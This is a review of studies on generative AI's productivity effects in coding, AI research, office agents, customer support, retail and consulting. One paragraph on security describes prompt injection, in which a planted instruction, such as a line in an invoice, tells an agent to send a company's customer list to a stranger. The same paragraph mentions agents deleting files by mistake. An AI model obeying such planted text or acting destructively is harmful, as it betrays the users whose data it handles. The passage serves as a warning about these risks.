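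Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many repairs. These checks would miss faults that take months to appear, or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study shows that the company merged more changes, but it does not measure what they were worth to customers. The company was also spending over ten times as much on AI per pull request as in July 2025.

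### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Demirer and colleagues estimate that agents raise commits by about 143% (109% from interactive agents and 34% from autonomous ones). Chen and Stratton estimate 20%. Both studies cover agents from 2025, so newer technology can't explain the difference.

The two studies' figures differ partly because they measure different groups. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who have started using an agent. Chen and Stratton follow everyone at a firm that has adopted one, including engineers who never open it, and they give this as the likely reason for their lower figures. Non-users lower the average, as they did in the Copilot trials.

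The two studies also average differently. Demirer and colleagues calculate a percentage change for each developer and then average the percentages, so a hobbyist counts as much as a professional. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output has risen by only 13%. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains, which raises the average. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits lowers the overall gain from 109% to roughly 70%.

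The rest may come from the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues have data only on public projects, many of them run by volunteers. A volunteer who enjoys working with an agent may spend more time programming, which the data would not show because GitHub does not record hours. Employees have less freedom to do that, and their colleagues must agree to each change. Chen and Stratton's estimates are probably the better guide for an employer. Their estimated 23% increase in pull requests is also close to the 24% that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found among early adopters at Microsoft.

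The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it is smaller at the stages closer to the finished product. Neither study assigned the tools at random, so people who were already busier may have been more likely to adopt them. That bias would probably inflate the gain at every stage, so it could not easily explain why the later stages gain so much less.

A bigger concern is that releases and issues may be poor measures of output. Many teams release software on a fixed schedule. If AI lets such a team put eight improvements into each release instead of five, the number of releases won't change. Chen and Stratton avoid that problem by counting resolved issues, but that count doesn't measure how well the new features work. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

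They also say they could not cover software that companies write for their own use. This gap is important for other industries because a hospital or an insurer that builds its own tools would benefit from cheaper programming without releasing anything to the public. Chen and Stratton's data include private company code, but they track it only until it goes live and don't measure whether it helped its users. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their figures may not apply elsewhere. Other industries may have smaller gains to begin with, but some also have fewer stages between the worker and the customer.

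### Faster AI research at Anthropic

An AI company has an unusually short path from code to product. Its researchers write programs to train and test models, run those programs themselves, and can measure the results with standard tests. They can learn whether a new training method works without first finding app-store customers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. Growth in computing power for training did not explain the change.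 METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR does not take payment for such work, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give it free use of their models.

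Even if overall progress doubled, the work behind it would have increased by much more. A model's abilities depend on both better methods and computing power for training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

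Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of the work, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times as much work is needed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but such self-reports are often too high.

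By Cotra's figures, a 900% gain in researchers' work raises the pace of progress by 100%, so about 11% of the gain carries through. That is a smaller share than on GitHub, where one sixth of the gain in commits reached releases. The pace of progress still doubles because the gain in researchers' work is so large.

In the GitHub example with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited extra work at one stage adds at most 26%, so a doubling would be impossible if Anthropic's research followed the same pattern. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, either AI research can make much better use of extra work than ordinary software production can, or AI has sped up the other stages too. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive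 self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and models may be improving more slowly at work whose quality is harder to judge.

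## Coding tools in the hands of people who are not programmers

A coding agent can produce documents the same way it reconciles spreadsheets, by writing and running small programs. For example, it can draft a report by reading the notes in a folder and running a program that produces a formatted document.

Web forms are more awkward because their designers expected a person with a mouse. An agent can work through the screen instead, where the model receives pictures of the page and replies with clicks and typing. This is still slow. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that awards partial credit. The model took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

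### One task from start to finish

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) describes a small office task done with Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Willison, who is a programmer, gave it access to a folder of unpublished blog posts and asked it to find the drafts started in the past three months, check that they weren't already on the blog, and suggest the ones closest to ready.

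The agent ran a command to list every text file changed in the past 90 days and found 46 drafts. It checked their topics and searched Willison's site 44 times to see which had already appeared. Then it recommended three, with reasons for each.

Willison thought this a good answer, but one of the three suggestions was wrong. It was a set of upgrade instructions that he had already published elsewhere and never meant for the blog. The agent didn't find the published copy because it had searched only the blog, as asked. Its command also didn't quite match the request, because it selected files by the date they were last changed. A two-year-old draft with a newly corrected typo would have counted as recent. A programmer can see this by reading the command, but most office workers can't.

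Willison easily spotted the wrong suggestion because he had written the drafts. Someone who has an agent go through a thousand invoices from strangers has no such advantage, and checking the result could take much of the time the agent saved.

### Office agents built from coding agents

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. It might sort a messy downloads folder, turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, or draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that developers had quickly begun using Claude Code for much besides coding. Willison found Cowork to be little more than Claude Code with a friendlier interface and a *sandbox*, which keeps the agent away from the user's other files.

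OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Work, which uses the technology behind Codex. It connects to email, calendars and customer databases, produces spreadsheets and slides, and can repeat a task on a schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports that the company's finance staff cut their month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours. Other industries would want that kind of gain, but a product announcement is weak evidence for it.

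### Who uses these tools, and for what

People still use coding agents mostly for software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People spent 56% of the sessions writing, fixing or testing code, 17% operating software, and 14% planning or exploring. Another 13% produced data analysis or documents, a share that rose from about 10% to 20% over the period.

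Anthropic had a model infer each user's occupation from the transcript, which worked for about 70% of sessions. Software and mathematical occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and science. Management, sales and law grew fastest among the occupations outside software.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that office workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users in June, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of Codex users at client companies had grown 108-fold in legal departments since February, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering.

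The 108-fold growth started from very few people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by OpenAI employees, covers the same product up to June 2026. Among business customers using ChatGPT or Codex, only 17.3% had used Codex in the previous four weeks. The average user in a legal job got 1.9% of their AI output from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT, while the average engineer got 26.8% from Codex.

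Office workers also use agents for much technical work. In OpenAI's sample of company messages, almost 60% of designers' messages to agents were for coding, and 32% of recruiters' messages were for operating software systems and other agents. So a coding agent often adds programming to a job rather than just speeding up existing work. OpenAI thinks agents have spread more slowly in general office work because the tasks come with little context, are hard to specify and lack clear tests of success.

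Use can spread quickly once a company pushes for it. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The company had been running training sessions and set no limits on use. Johnston and colleagues argue that large differences in use between workplaces with the same models must come partly from training, access to files and management. But more use does not necessarily mean more finished work. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text in June as in the previous November, which does not imply that the department handled 13 times as many contracts.

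People from other occupations seem able to get working programs out of these tools. Anthropic counted a session as a *verified success* if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of this, such as passed tests or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that changed code, the verified success rate was 34% for software workers and 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

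Subject knowledge mattered more than coding skill. Users who seemed new to a task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation program must enforce.

The small gap between occupations may overstate how well non-programmers did. They may have attempted easier programs, and a user who can't read code may confirm that a program works when it contains a hidden fault. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

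### Faster work and more valuable work

METR asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Most were not software engineers, but they had programmed for 12 years on average, so the survey provides little evidence about accountants or recruiters.

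The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of the work in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question was how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

As in METR's study of its own staff's transcripts, value rises less than speed because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR uses the term *Cadillac tasks* for work such as using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project. After the search through the drafts, Willison asked Cowork "just for fun" for an animated page encouraging him to publish, and it made one with rockets and confetti. A programmer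 might have needed hours to make the page by hand and probably would not have made it at all.

METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

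- The old day's work, which took eight hours, now takes six. By that measure, productivity has risen by 8/6 − 1, or 33%.
- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI. By that measure, productivity has risen by 12/8 − 1, or 50%.

The rise in value should be between 33% and 50%. The 33% figure leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that has become faster. The 50% figure counts each extra pull request as worth the full hour it would have taken before, although the engineer didn't think it worth an hour then. To get an exact figure, METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × pull requests. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or by 41%.

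The range widens as the tool improves. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure of the gain | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the work | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The ordering assumes that people know where AI helps and divide their time sensibly. Someone who overestimates the tool and spends the week building dashboards could fall below the lowest figure.

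The gap between the speed-up and the value of the result should be especially wide for people who can't program. If a recruiter builds a small scheduling tool in two hours, and would have needed 200 hours to learn programming and build it by hand, the speed-up is a hundredfold, but the tool is worth only the time it saves the recruiter's team.

The same problem affects estimates for professionals. Epoch AI adapted METR's transcript method to the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project, again using language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also treats these estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved.

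METR has several reasons for doubting its respondents' answers, besides the overestimates in its 2025 trial:

- Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.
- Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same answer, but the answers differed noticeably.
- Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

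Respondents also estimated that their gain a year earlier, in March 2025, was 1.3 times. METR's trial found a slowdown at about that time, though it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. The survey's estimate of 1.4 to 2 times is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Even when coding tools do save time, they may save it on a less important part of the job. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions in a study of research use. Anthropic estimated that data analysis takes up 27.6% of researchers' time. Even if that time fell to zero, output per hour would rise by at most 38%, assuming the rest of the work took as long as before. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

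### Tools that staff build for themselves

The effects of homemade tools are hard to measure, because the tools don't appear in app stores and usage records show only that someone made them. OpenAI quotes a marketing manager at the software company Zapier who used ChatGPT Work to build a system that reviews thousands of sales leads a month and has revealed "seven figures in potential sales". OpenAI chose this example, so it may not be typical, and the sales may never be made.

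*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic about its own staff, found that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools. Closed sales are much closer to final output than lines of code are. But sales per person would also rise if more customers wanted Claude, and employees may have taken up new tools when they had more to do.

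The same study found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

Homemade tools also need upkeep. If the sales department renames a column in its spreadsheet, a program that reads the column may stop working or, worse, give wrong totals. A software team has tests and colleagues who know the code, but a recruiter who builds a tool may have neither, and may later leave. An agent can often fix a fault, but only after somebody notices it. None of these usage studies measures how long such tools last or how much time people spend fixing them.

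Security is a bigger worry. An agent that reads outside documents is open to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file. An invoice might contain text telling the agent to send the company's customer list to a stranger. Anthropic warned of this in its launch notice, and said that Cowork might also delete files if it misread an instruction. On its help page, Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought unfair to ask of people who don't program. It also recommended keeping sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from the agent, which would rule out much of an accountant's job.

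The companies have since added safeguards. In ChatGPT Work, administrators can restrict which tools an agent uses, and a second model reviews important actions before the agent takes them. On OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22% with the previous model to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. A 2.4% failure rate would still be too high for an agent that makes payments if everyday work were anywhere near as risky as the test.

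The largest gains may not come from individual experiments. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which an employee with a homemade tool can't do alone.

### Software has not become cheaper

If cheaper programming is reaching other industries through the software they buy, software prices should fall. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that US software prices have instead risen. It suggests that part of the increase may reflect AI features vendors have added. The rise in software prices, together with higher prices for data-centre goods such as memory chips, was large enough to raise overall inflation.

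Software prices can rise even if programming gets much cheaper, because writing code is only one of a vendor's costs. Suppose coding makes up 20% of those costs and AI cuts it in half. The vendor could then lower its price by 10%. But if it also adds an AI assistant that costs 15% of the original total to run, its total costs end up 5% higher than before. A vendor with few competitors may also keep the savings as profit.

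Buyers may be better off even when software prices rise. An insurer that pays 5% more for a program that now drafts its letters may have got a bargain, and price indices may not fully capture such improvements. But customers who don't want the drafting feature pay more without benefiting from it.

Price statistics also miss software that a firm makes for itself. Cowork was available for $20 a month within days of its launch. A small firm that uses it to build a stock list, instead of paying for a commercial one, saves money without any vendor cutting its price. If enough firms did this, vendors might have to charge less, but prices have risen, which suggests that any such pressure is still weak.

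## Customer service and online selling

A support agent's reply goes to the customer without waiting for a colleague's review or a software release, so an agent who works faster can resolve more cases the same day. Customer service should therefore be a good place for AI gains to reach final output, and Goldman Sachs finds that the gains firms report are concentrated there and in software. Experiments at an online retailer measure AI's effect on sales.

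### How a support assistant works

An AI support assistant reads the conversation, looks up company information such as the customer's order or a help page, and drafts a reply. The more cautious approach is to show the draft only to a human agent, who can send, edit or ignore it. The alternative is to send the reply directly to the customer and have a person step in when the AI can't finish the job.

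*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an early assistant of the first kind. Its developer further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on past support chats, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took. The training gave more weight to chats by the best agents. During chats, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant pages of the company's technical documentation. It made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data.

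### Faster answers at a software company

The company in the study sells business software to small US firms. Most of its support agents work in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasts about 40 minutes. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21.

The study compared agents before and after they started using the tool, but they had little say in when they started. Each had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people gave the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of places. Members of the same team therefore started at different times, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who had just started with those who had not yet started. Managers chose who went first and might have chosen their best people, but the estimated gain grew when the researchers replaced each agent's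 starting date with the date the team's first member started. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although the records of its control group are missing.

Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The extra speed did not lead to worse answers, as neither the share of chats that ended with the problem solved (82% beforehand) nor customer satisfaction clearly changed.

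But customers don't have more problems just because agents work faster. If agents resolve 15% more cases per hour, the same caseload takes about 13% fewer hours, and the company can use the saved time to shorten queues or employ fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or the company's overall demand for staff, so the study doesn't show who benefited.

The gains went mostly to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth saw no clear gain, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant probably helped weaker agents more because it passed on habits that the best agents already had. This is especially useful in call centres, where by industry estimates 60% of agents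 leave each year, so many are always new.

The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours, so the researchers could see how agents managed without it. Even during these outages, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents first had access, and the reduction grew with the number of months they had used it. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. These agents seem to have learned from the tool, whereas METR's researchers worried that programmers might lose skills by relying on one. The evidence is thin, though, because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual.

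### Better ratings, but just as many repeat contacts

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial of a similar assistant at Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Two of the researchers work for Alibaba. Customers with a problem such as a late parcel or a refund first talk to an older chatbot, and human agents take the cases it can't resolve. The trial covered 5,940 of these agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, the new assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution to 2,895 of them, chosen at random.

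| Measure | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Dissatisfied customers, among those who gave a rating | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Chats followed by another about the same problem within three days | 38% | no clear change | no clear change |

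The last two columns differ because agents with access used a suggestion in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. As in the Copilot trials, the researchers adjusted for this to estimate the effect of use.

The assistant shortens chats only slightly because identifying the problem takes up only about 8% of a chat. Agents often spend much of the rest waiting for a seller or for approval of a solution. Cutting the time spent identifying the problem by 27.6% shortens the whole chat by about 2%. The measured reduction was about 4%, because agents who used the assistant also replied faster later in the chat. At the software company, agents spent most of a 40-minute chat working out what was wrong, so a tool that helped with diagnosis could save much more time.

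The trial also shows why ratings can mislead. The assistant did not change Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer, so a customer who is ineligible for a refund still gets refused, only sooner and in better words. That customer may give a higher rating and still contact Alibaba again the next day. A manager who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the assistant was solving more problems, but the trial found no drop in repeat contacts.

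A manager who looked only at repeat contacts would miss the improvement in service, which still has some value. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure, because customers who give up in frustration don't return either. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so the ratings may not represent everyone. Taobao's agents seem to have resolved about the same share of problems as before, in about 1% less time, and left customers somewhat happier.

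The effect varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues divided them into five groups by their ratings before the trial. Access raised the lowest group's average rating by 0.81 points and lowered the highest group's by 0.28. The share of customers who came back within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points in the highest group, with no clear change in the others.

The suggested cause is that agents handle two or three chats at once. Top agents who used the assistant spent more time in their other chats before returning to the first one, and replied more slowly when they did. More of their customers made contact again within ten minutes, which may mean they felt abandoned. Ni and colleagues found little sign that the top agents had received worse suggestions or followed them too readily. These agents used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% in the lowest group.

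Some of this pattern may be chance. With or without AI, agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, and those with unusually high ratings tend to do worse. Comparing them with similar agents in the control group should correct for this. But the estimated gain for the lowest group is about as large as the group's entire rise in ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which would mean that similar agents without the assistant did not improve. So the true effects at both extremes may be smaller than estimated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slight declines in quality among top agents, so the harm to them is more likely to be real.

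### Seven experiments at an online retailer

Resolved cases are a support department's final output, but retailers care about sales. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments at a large online shopping platform that sells across borders in about 20 languages. One of the researchers works for the platform and two were consultants to it. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, each time for a random group of customers or, for Google adverts, products. It kept its usual service for the rest.

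| Use of AI | Usual practice | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic notice that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Rewriting customers' search queries | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, often short or missing | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 messages written by people | Sales up 1.6%, possibly chance |
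| Titles of Google adverts | Titles written by people | Sales down 4.5%, possibly chance |
| Defending sellers when a buyer disputes a payment | Human agents | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live support chats | English-speaking agents without translation | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The last two figures come from the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether chance could explain them.

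The gain from AI depended mostly on what it replaced. The platform had too few agents to answer most questions before a purchase, so the 16.3% gain is relative to no help. In another experiment, customers who talked to the chatbot spent 3.7% more than customers who talked to a person, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sales were highest when the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a person. They were 25% higher than with no help and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, although the evidence for the second figure is weak.

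The product descriptions followed the same pattern. Adding an AI-written description raised sales by 6.5% for products whose English description had been missing or shorter than 50 words, but made no clear difference for products that already had a longer one.

The adverts probably did badly because nobody had trained the model for advertising. It rewrote the title for a pair of sunglasses in tidier English but dropped the words "New Arrival", which shoppers look for. Google showed the adverts with AI-written titles less often, and fewer people clicked on them. The sales figure may understate how well the marketing messages worked. Only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received AI-written messages, and only 0.16% of customers bought anything, so a few large orders could change total sales a lot. The share of customers who bought something is a steadier measure, and it rose by 3%.

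In the four experiments with higher sales, more people bought something, while the average buyer spent about the same. Customers did not seem to regret buying, since their ratings did not fall and they returned no more of their purchases than before. With the AI-written descriptions, they returned 3.9% fewer.

### From sales to productivity

Fang and colleagues interpret these sales gains as gains in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Both groups of customers saw the same prices, so the higher sales came from selling more goods rather than charging more. The platform also used about the same staff and equipment for both groups, so all the growth in output counts as productivity. For example, if better search raises a shop's sales from 1,000 items a day to 1,029, with the same prices and inputs, total factor productivity rises by 2.9%.

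The weak point is the claim that inputs stayed the same. It is plausible for the search engine or the product page, where an extra customer costs almost nothing. But somebody has to buy, pack and ship the extra 29 items, so the shop as a whole uses more inputs. Training and running the AI models also costs money. The researchers assume that this cost is tiny compared with the platform's business, but they did not observe all of it and can't calculate the return on investment. They have since retitled the paper *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, which describes the findings better.

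Fang and colleagues add up the four positive effects over a year to estimate a combined gain of $4.63 to $5.18 per customer. The sum includes the marketing messages, whose effect on sales may be zero, and leaves out the adverts, whose estimated effect was negative. They equate it to 5.5% to 6.2% of the growth in worldwide online spending per user between 2023 and 2024, which is much less than the same share of spending itself.

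A gain for one seller may not be a gain for the market. Suppose a shopper wants a phone case and asks two shops whether a certain model fits. The shop with a chatbot answers at once and makes the sale. It sells one more phone case, the other shop sells one fewer, and total sales don't change. When the second shop installs a chatbot too, the first loses its advantage, and both now pay for AI.

The experiments can't show how often this happened, because the researchers saw only what people bought on one platform. Where they could check, customers had not cut back on other purchases on that platform. Customers may still have bought less from rival shops, or bought something in December instead of January. The experiments lasted from one day to two months, which is too short to reveal much about either possibility.

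Part of the benefit would remain even if every shop had the same tools. Shoppers would still find the right case sooner and be less likely to send it back, which saves time and postage. With the improved search, customers looked at 1.5% fewer products before they bought one. Less would remain in advertising, because only one advert can have the top place on a page. The 2% to 3% gains from search and descriptions therefore best describe what an early adopter can gain, and the gain for retail as a whole is probably smaller.

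### When AI answers alone

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has made the best-known attempt to hand customer service over to AI. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, early in 2024, or two-thirds of the total. CX Dive, a trade publication, reports that customers had an answer in under two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reports that by the end of the year the company's total wage bill was shrinking, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had promised the remaining staff part of the savings as faster pay rises.

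In May 2025, Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski acknowledged that AI had cut costs but had not met the company's standards for customer experience (FinTech Weekly, *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*). He now wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person (Maginative, *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*), but he denied that the company was turning away from AI (Mousicos, 2025, *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*).

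The figures support him on that point. After Klarna gave up on automating nearly everything, the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and the company intended some of the new staff to replace agents at outside contractors. In November 2025, CXM (2025) reported that Klarna estimated the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company about $60 million.

All these numbers come from Klarna, and none of them includes a comparison group. The company also says that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with a human agent. An analyst quoted by CX Dive calls Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and says customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Both accounts could be true. If the assistant gets easier questions than human agents do, equal satisfaction does not mean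 equal quality, because easy questions should leave customers happier.

An AI that handles two-thirds of chats can save much less than two-thirds of the labour if it takes the easy ones. Suppose an easy question takes an agent 5 minutes, a hard one takes 20, and two of every three chats are easy. Three chats then take 30 minutes of work, and an AI that answers the two easy ones saves 10 of those minutes, or one third. The agents' average time per chat doubles from 10 minutes to 20 because they now handle only hard questions, although they work no more slowly than before.

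The AI also has to recognise which questions it can't handle. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that asks customers in a regulated industry what has happened and sends them to the right team, without trying to solve the problem itself. In tests on invented cases, its sorting was up to 30.6% more accurate than the older system's. It also found more than 90% of the cases that needed a person, but customers in the cases it missed might not reach one. Automatic scoring of the conversations agreed with human judges 76% to 92% of the time on objective points, but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy. A company that relies on automatic scores may therefore be slow to notice that customers feel badly treated.

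*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a second randomised experiment at Taobao, from August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI resolved some standard cases by itself and passed the ones it couldn't finish to a person. How well these handovers worked depended on why the AI had failed, how early the person stepped in and how much effort they made. The workers also did better on the chats that the AI never handled, perhaps because the AI had left them more time.

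## Office and professional work

Most office work has no simple measure of output like the number of cases a call centre resolves or the sales a shop makes. A consultant's report informs a decision that other people make weeks later, and nobody records how much the report contributed. Researchers have therefore either graded people's work on a set task or used indirect measures, such as time spent on email, staff estimates of time saved, and pay.

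### Set tasks for writers and consultants

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. According to Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, people in that group spent an average of about three minutes before pasting in a large block of text, presumably from ChatGPT, and another 14 minutes editing it. They finished ten minutes sooner than people without the tool, a saving of 37%. At that rate, someone who wrote such texts all day could produce about 59% more of them.

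The texts also got better. Graders who didn't know which writers had used ChatGPT scored its users about 0.45 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average text above roughly two thirds of those written without AI. Weaker writers gained the most.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher, according to Imas. But on work outside the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without AI. They seem to have trusted a confident wrong answer. The researchers call the limit of what a model can do a "jagged frontier", because a task it does well may look no easier than one it fails.

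GPT-4 is now old, and current models might well succeed where it failed. But failures are still hard to notice, because a consultant who recommends closing a factory may not find out for years whether that was right, whereas a programmer can run the code.

In a newer experiment, AI helped less educated people most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by working out from several sources what was going wrong in a business and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with little or no education beyond high school and by 0.83 among the more educated. The gap between the two education groups shrank by three quarters, and less educated people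 with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Those who had used it on the main task did no worse than the others, so they had probably not just copied answers they didn't understand. But the chat logs show that people could score well on the main task by relying heavily on the assistant and making little effort. Among heavy users, only those who had also worked hard at the task did much better on the later questions.

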